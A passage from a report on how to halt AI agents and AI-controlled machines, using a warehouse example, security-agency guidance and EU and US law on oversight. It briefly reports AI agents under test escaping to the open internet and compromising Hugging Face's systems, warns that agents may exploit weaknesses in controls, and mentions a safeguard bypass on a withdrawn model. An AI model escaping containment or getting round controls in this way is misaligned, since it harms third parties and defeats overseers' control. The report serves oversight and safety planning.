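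A gateway can also limit losses before anyone notices a problem. Suppose it lets the agent spend at most 20,000 an hour and holds any further orders for a buyer to review. The agent could then have placed at most 20,000 in unwanted orders in the hour between the faulty update and the halt. Without a cap, the loss depends on how quickly the agent spends and how long people take to notice and act. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, argued in August 2026 that detecting incidents afterwards will not be enough. He was responding to AI models that had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet during evaluations.

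The gateway may also have faults. Turner reports that the NCSC warns agents could find and exploit weaknesses in technical controls, and so recommends several layers of isolation. In the warehouse, the purchasing system could enforce its own limits and reject the agent's login once someone has revoked it, even if the gateway still passes requests on.

Outsiders may also need to stop an agent. Perez recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI agents under test reached the open internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, but it didn't know the source and couldn't halt the agents themselves. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. The NCSC wants organisations to make their agents' activity easy to attribute. For example, if each booking is marked as made by an agent and includes a phone number,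 a carrier that receives 12 unusual bookings in an hour could call the warehouse.

### Human control and fallback

According to Turner, the NCSC's advice covers agents that need approval, agents under supervision and agents that run without review. For riskier uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight, technical limits and named people responsible for the agent. The warehouse could let routine orders go out under supervision and require approval for any order worth more than 5,000.

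Robot jobs need more care because they move physical objects. The computers that monitor and run physical equipment are called "operational technology", and the most detailed official advice on AI in such systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies from the US, Australia and five more countries. The advice is voluntary and meant for operators of critical infrastructure, but most of it makes sense for a warehouse.

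CISA observes that companies typically use predictive models close to the machines and large language models in business software. An agent that orders kettles and also releases robot jobs affects both the business software and the machines. CISA's guidance says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for physical equipment. The agent may therefore suggest which pallets to move, but it should have no way to mute a robot's scanner, reset an emergency stop or unlock a zone.

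CISA advises companies to limit what AI does without a human in the loop when it actively controls equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. CISA expects human involvement to improve safety, reliability and trust, and to keep people in practice, but its guidance doesn't measure these benefits. A shift leader who approves 80 robot jobs one at a time will probably do no better than the paid testers in Anthropic's coding study, few of whom refused a dangerous command. Approving one plan for the whole batch, with a map of the affected aisles, gives the shift leader something to judge.

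More specifically, CISA suggests creating points at which a person has to step in, based on safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, or changes in the system's state. In the example, the purchasing system could pause the agent when it orders more than three times the usual daily amount. It could also compare the stock file with the robots' record of where the pallets are. Either check would probably have caught the problem with the kettles sooner than the buyer did.

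The guidance also calls for mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual work. Companies should decide in advance how poor the AI's output has to be before they switch, and their existing emergency plans should include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. When they buy equipment with built-in AI, the contract should specify when they can disable the AI features and give the operator that choice.

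As with an AI controller in a cooling plant, switching off the agent is safe only if the fallback control works. In this warehouse, the obvious fallback is the old rule of ordering more whenever fewer than 200 units remain. That rule relies on the same stock file, which lists 20 kettles, so it would also lead to an order for more. Staff have to correct the file or count the shelves before they switch to the rule.

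CISA prefers designs in which the plant's network sends data out without giving the AI lasting access. A warehouse can apply this to robot jobs by having the agent write its proposed jobs to a list outside the robot network. The fleet manager collects the list every few minutes and checks each job against its own rules. Staff can stop new jobs by setting the fleet manager not to collect the list, even if they can't reach the agent.

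Some warehouses may not need an agent for most of this work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to consider other, potentially less risky solutions for repetitive tasks. If a fixed rule can reorder 90% of the products, the agent needs permission to order only the rest, and staff have less to undo when the agent fails.

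### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

In roughly 80% of the 1,213 AI incidents that Perez studied, nobody stopped the system. Among the cases involving physical harm or an AI agent where a stop was possible but absent, most lacked the technical capacity for one. The warehouse fits that pattern because the technician had the authority to stop the orders but no quick way to do it.

Two language models from different laboratories independently coded the incidents under a protocol that Perez had fixed in advance. The protocol makes it harder to pick convenient results, but it doesn't ensure accuracy, because both models may misread a vague report in the same way. Random mistakes are still unlikely to explain the main result. If the models had miscoded one in ten of the incidents with a stop and one in ten of those without, the true share without a stop would be about 88%, higher than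 the reported share.

Selective reporting is a bigger problem. When someone halts an agent before it does harm, there is usually nothing to report, so a collection of harms will contain too few successful stops. The 80% therefore can't show how often people fail to stop AI systems in general. The finding about what was missing is more useful to a company but less certain, because deciding whether someone could have stopped a system takes more judgement than noting that nobody did. Having people check a random sample would show how reliable that finding is.

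### When the supplier withdraws the model

A warehouse can also lose its agent when an outside party orders a stop. On 12 June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Perez adds that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

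The directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on a Friday, late evening in Europe. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. The government believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, reports that Anthropic considered the problem too narrow to justify withdrawing the model but complied. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days later, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the method.

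The government used export-control powers for this stop, not a law on stopping AI, although a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act has been before Congress since July. The legal basis makes little difference to a customer, since a warehouse that relied on Fable 5 could not refuse the stop or choose its timing.

Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few warehouses would have chosen to depend on it, though some might have come to depend on it without deciding to. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that the risk is greater where software automatically adopts a supplier's latest model. It advises companies to check model names, aliases, routing and fallback behaviour to find which systems still call the withdrawn models.

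If the agent's model is unavailable and the software silently falls back to another, the warehouse keeps running on a model that nobody has tested for its orders. The new model might read "20" in a stock file differently. It is safer to test a second model in advance on several months of past orders and let the software switch only to that one. If no tested model is available, the agent should halt and leave the work to the fixed rule and the staff.

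Staff should also respond differently to a withdrawn model than to a faulty agent. If the agent has been ordering wrongly, they should freeze its queues and cancel what they can. If the supplier has withdrawn the model, the queued orders are probably fine, and freezing them would cause shortages. The main problem then is unfinished work, such as 30 orders for which the agent hadn't yet booked a carrier. Staff can finish this work only if the purchasing system, and not just the agent, records which orders still need a carrier.

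They also need enough people. Suppose the agent normally places 300 orders and makes 60 carrier bookings a day. By hand, an order takes four minutes and a booking six, so each day's work would take 26 hours, more than three people can do in eight-hour shifts. If the fixed rule handles 80% of the orders, the remaining work takes 10 hours a day. Two people could manage that for 19 days, provided they still know how to use the carriers' booking systems.

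Choosing a different supplier only partly reduces the risk. CISA warns that foreign governments may direct businesses in their countries to act against a customer's interests, but Anthropic's American customers lost access too, on their own government's order. CISA suggests asking suppliers whether their AI can run on the customer's premises without a constant internet connection. A model on the warehouse's own computers would keep working after the supplier cut access, though a government could still forbid its use.

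The warehouse can test how well it would cope without the model by cutting the link to it for a day, at a quiet time of year and with staff warned in advance. If 40 orders are still waiting for a truck that evening, the fallback needs more people or better rules. A second, unannounced test on a Friday evening would show whether the night shift knows what to do.

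## What the law requires

A company that wants to halt an AI system needs a working stop, someone allowed to use it, and conditions for restarting. European Union (EU) law requires the stop for some industrial systems but leaves the company to make most decisions about who may use it and when the system may restart.

The two most relevant EU laws are the AI Act of 2024, which sets duties for AI systems it classifies as "high-risk", and the Machinery Regulation of 2023, which covers the design of machines, including those with AI. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the high-risk duties and changed how the two laws interact. As a result, the AI Act's requirement for a "stop" button will not apply directly to factory robots.

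### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online text of the amended act, lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect problems;
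- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

Suppose a provider sells software that assigns warehouse workers to tasks according to their past speed. The shift leader has to know that the software's estimates are unreliable for new staff and see why it moved someone. The shift leader must also be able to move that person back, or switch the software off and return to an ordinary rota. The provider can build these safeguards into the software or tell the warehouse how to arrange them, but they must match the system's risks and how autonomously it operates.

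The requirement on over-reliance is probably the weakest. A provider might try to meet it with an on-screen warning, but that doesn't give a busy shift leader more time to check. The EDPS cautions that rules based on overly simple assumptions about human oversight may create duties that are unclear or lack detail.

The power to override is better suited to an AI that gives advice than to one that protects people. If a model detects a person and stops a robot, overriding the model means the robot keeps moving. Article 14 grants its powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can withhold that override and still give people a way to stop the robot. But the article doesn't distinguish between a right to stop a machine and a right to force it to run, and a careless provider could treat them alike.

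### Duties of the company that uses the system

The European Commission's *Article 26* applies to deployers, the companies that use high-risk systems. A warehouse operator using such a system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

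"Authority" is the most useful word in that list. A shift leader who has to phone head office before switching off the software doesn't have it, however well trained they are. But the article doesn't require someone with authority to be present whenever the system runs, and it leaves companies free to organise their own staff. A warehouse could name one competent person for the day shift and nobody for the night shift.

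Deployers also have to monitor the system. According to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), they must inform the relevant parties and suspend use if there is a risk. The company needs only a reason to think that the system may present a risk, not proof of harm. However, the duty falls on the company and doesn't give the worker who first notices the problem a personal right to stop anything.

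### Which factory and warehouse systems are high-risk

An AI system can become high-risk in two ways, which the Commission explained in draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The first is under product-safety law, if the system is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product. The second is through a list of sensitive uses, which includes managing workers and running critical infrastructure.

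The Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that a company uses solely for non-safety purposes, such as better performance, convenience or quality control, no longer qualifies. But AI still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its main purpose. Whether a robot's AI qualifies therefore depends partly on whether the robot has separate protections that would keep people safe if the AI failed.

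The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment when a safety function depends on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this covers a model that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes, so some of the answers in the table are only probable.

| System | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model that detects people and stops a robot | Probably | It performs a safety function |
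| Learned model that keeps a humanoid upright during a stop | Probably | Its failure could injure someone |
| Route planner for robots with separate scanners and brakes | Probably not | Its mistakes mainly cost time |
| AI controller that saves energy in a cooling system | Usually not | It improves performance, and other controls protect the equipment |
| Software that orders stock, chooses boxes or sets prices | No | It is neither a safety component nor a listed use |
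| Software that evaluates workers or assigns tasks by their individual speed | Yes | Managing workers in this way is a listed use |

Ordinary factories and warehouses don't count as critical infrastructure. Addleshaw Goddard lists the categories as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A large data centre might count as critical digital infrastructure, but the AI would also have to directly protect the site's physical integrity. A model that controls the fire alarms could do that, while one that reduces electricity costs usually doesn't.

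A company can't avoid the EU's rules on AI used to manage workers by having a manager sign every decision. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* reports that a system may still be high-risk if its output heavily influences how the company evaluates workers. This reading is sensible because people often approve what software recommends.

In a typical warehouse, Article 14 applies most clearly to software that manages people. It doesn't cover the agent that ordered far too many kettles, although that agent's mistakes could cost more than a badly planned shift. The high-risk duties are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company can lose a lot of money without harming any of these.

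### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. The main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006 |
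| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as managing workers (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in other regulated products (originally 2 August 2027), and the deadline for new AI rules on machinery |

The AI Act lists product laws in two groups, Section A and Section B. Its high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by Section A, while products covered by Section B get their AI requirements through their own laws. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Pressure equipment stayed in Section A, so Article 14 could still apply directly to an AI safety component of a pressurised vessel in a chemical plant.

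The Commission must now write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. It must also reflect the AI Act's articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP explains that this simplifies the procedure for robot makers, who in principle won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

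Article 26 is not on the list of articles that the Commission must reflect in Annex III. Adding it would also be hard, because Annex III covers how manufacturers design and build machines, while Article 26 covers how companies use AI. A manufacturer will have to make oversight of the robot possible, but neither law will require the warehouse to give the person supervising the robot the authority to exercise that oversight.

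The AI Act requires companies to support their staff's understanding of AI, even for systems that are not high-risk. Read literally, the amended act applies this duty to a buyer's ordering software but, because of the move, not to high-risk AI in a robot. Any duty to train the robot's supervisor has to come from other workplace law.

Providers can keep selling old designs after the new duties start. If a provider first sells its worker-evaluation software in November 2027, a warehouse could buy a copy in 2029 without either company taking on the high-risk duties, as long as the design hasn't changed significantly. This means providers don't have to redesign finished products, but it also gives them a reason not to improve a poor stop function.

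### The Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) mainly binds manufacturers, including companies that build machines for their own use. Its definition of a safety component explicitly includes software. From January 2027 until the Commission adds requirements in 2028, AI in new machines will have to meet only those already in Annex III.

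For emergency stops, those requirements resemble ISO 13850. The annex also has rules for control systems with self-evolving behaviour. Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. It must record data on its safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year. It must also be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe. "Correct" seems to include measures other than stopping the machine, such as restoring an earlier version of the software, but the regulation doesn't specify who should make the correction or how quickly.

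Where relevant, mobile machines that work without constant human control need a supervisory function. According to HMS Networks, which sells equipment for this purpose, the supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine remotely. The supervisor must also be able to stop and restart the machine or move it to a safe position, as Computer & Automation's *Forced to act* describes. The machine must not operate if the supervisory function is inactive, the same principle as the loss-of-signal rule for wireless pendants.

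The regulation doesn't limit how many machines one person may supervise. A warehouse could assign one person too many robots to respond in time, even if the manufacturer provided an excellent screen for supervising a single robot.

A warehouse can take on a manufacturer's duties by changing its machines. Suppose it installs software that doubles its robots' top speed, so they need much more room to stop. If the manufacturer didn't plan for this, and the warehouse has to fit longer-range scanners and alter the safety control system to use them, the change counts as a "substantial modification". The warehouse then has to show that the modified robots meet the regulation.

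A company that doesn't modify its machines gets most of its duties from older workplace-safety law. A 1989 EU directive requires employers to ensure that workers who face serious and imminent danger, and can't reach their superior, are able to take appropriate steps with their knowledge and the equipment available. Employers may not penalise workers for taking those steps unless the workers were careless or negligent. When a robot is about to hit someone, this comes close to a protected right to press the stop button. It gives much less protection to a worker who only thinks that an AI controller is behaving strangely.

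### The United States

US federal law has no general counterpart to Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and must guard workers against moving machine parts. These duties apply whether a learned model or a simple timer controls the machine. The general guarding rule doesn't require an emergency stop on every machine, but rules for some machines do.

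The US rule on locking out energy supplies, which Ajin USA failed to follow, is more exact about restarting machines. Before restoring power after maintenance, someone has to check that the machine is intact and that everyone is clear. The rule mostly covers repair and servicing, so it wouldn't help a warehouse decide when to restart an ordering agent.

In September 2026, California adopted a law against firing workers by AI alone. Because it covers decisions about workers, such as software firing a slow picker, it is closer to the AI Act's rules on managing staff than to rules on emergency stops. The state's refinery rule, which lets the qualified operator order a shutdown, is a better example of a legal veto over equipment.

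Several American proposals that mention shutdown are aimed at frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models. One is the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026. Perez reported in October 2026 that Congress had still not enacted any federal law on stopping AI. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

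Executive orders haven't settled the matter either. A federal order of June 2026 recognises the risks of frontier models and AI agents but, as Perez points out, doesn't specify who may order a company to halt one. California's executive order of September 2026 is also directed at frontier developers, not at factories or warehouses. Such measures would mainly affect a warehouse through its supplier, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 did, and wouldn't require it to plan for its unfinished orders.

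### Who must stop, on what evidence, and when work may resume

Perez surveyed forty instruments on AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. Korea's law, for instance, provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, and the EU's provides for a "stop" button, but providing a means to stop doesn't determine who should use it.

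For physical machines, the gap is smaller than it looks from this count, because older laws on machinery and workplaces already cover deliberate restarts, guards and imminent danger. The gap is widest for systems whose failures develop slowly or appear only on a screen. If an AI controller starts moving valves in unfamiliar ways, the law gives little guidance on whether the operator should switch it off at once, phone a colleague or keep watching.

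For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, Article 14 normally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article has no similarly detailed rule for the "stop" button.

There is a good case for leaving such details to standards and employers. A rule that any worker may stop the equipment is right for a robot cell but could be disastrous for a refinery. Requiring two people to agree makes sense before restarting a reactor, but not before stopping a robot that is pinning someone to a wall. Engineers can also revise a standard without changing the law, employers know who is on each shift, and a very detailed law might only add paperwork.

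This argument is strongest for technical matters, such as braking rates and button design, and weaker for authority and blame. Equipment standards can't prevent a manager from punishing someone for a needless halt, and employers who lose money from each stop have a reason to discourage workers from stopping machines. Relying on standards can also be slow, as the EU's delays show.

The law could instead require each company to decide and record, for every system that can injure people or cause serious losses, who may stop it on each shift, which signs justify a stop, and who approves the restart. The company would also promise not to penalise anyone for a stop made in good faith. California's refinery rule already requires part of this. An inspector could check the written answers by asking night-shift workers the same questions.

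Perez wants to go further, with a duty to maintain the ability to stop an AI agent at every point where it can be halted. In the kettle example, the duty would have covered the order queue and the login as well as the agent's process. He also proposes emergency powers to order a stop at the infrastructure level, and access for regulators to the evidence that would justify it. The duty would be useful even in a small warehouse. The emergency powers would need more safeguards, since a mistaken order could halt many businesses that have done nothing wrong.

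EU countries can strengthen workers' authority to stop machines without waiting for the Commission. The Machinery Regulation lets them set rules to protect people who use machines, provided the rules don't allow changes to a machine that conflict with the regulation. The AI Act also allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better than the Act does (amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke, 2026). A union and a warehouse operator could therefore agree that a worker supervising robots may halt the fleet without asking permission, and that nobody loses a bonus because of the stop.
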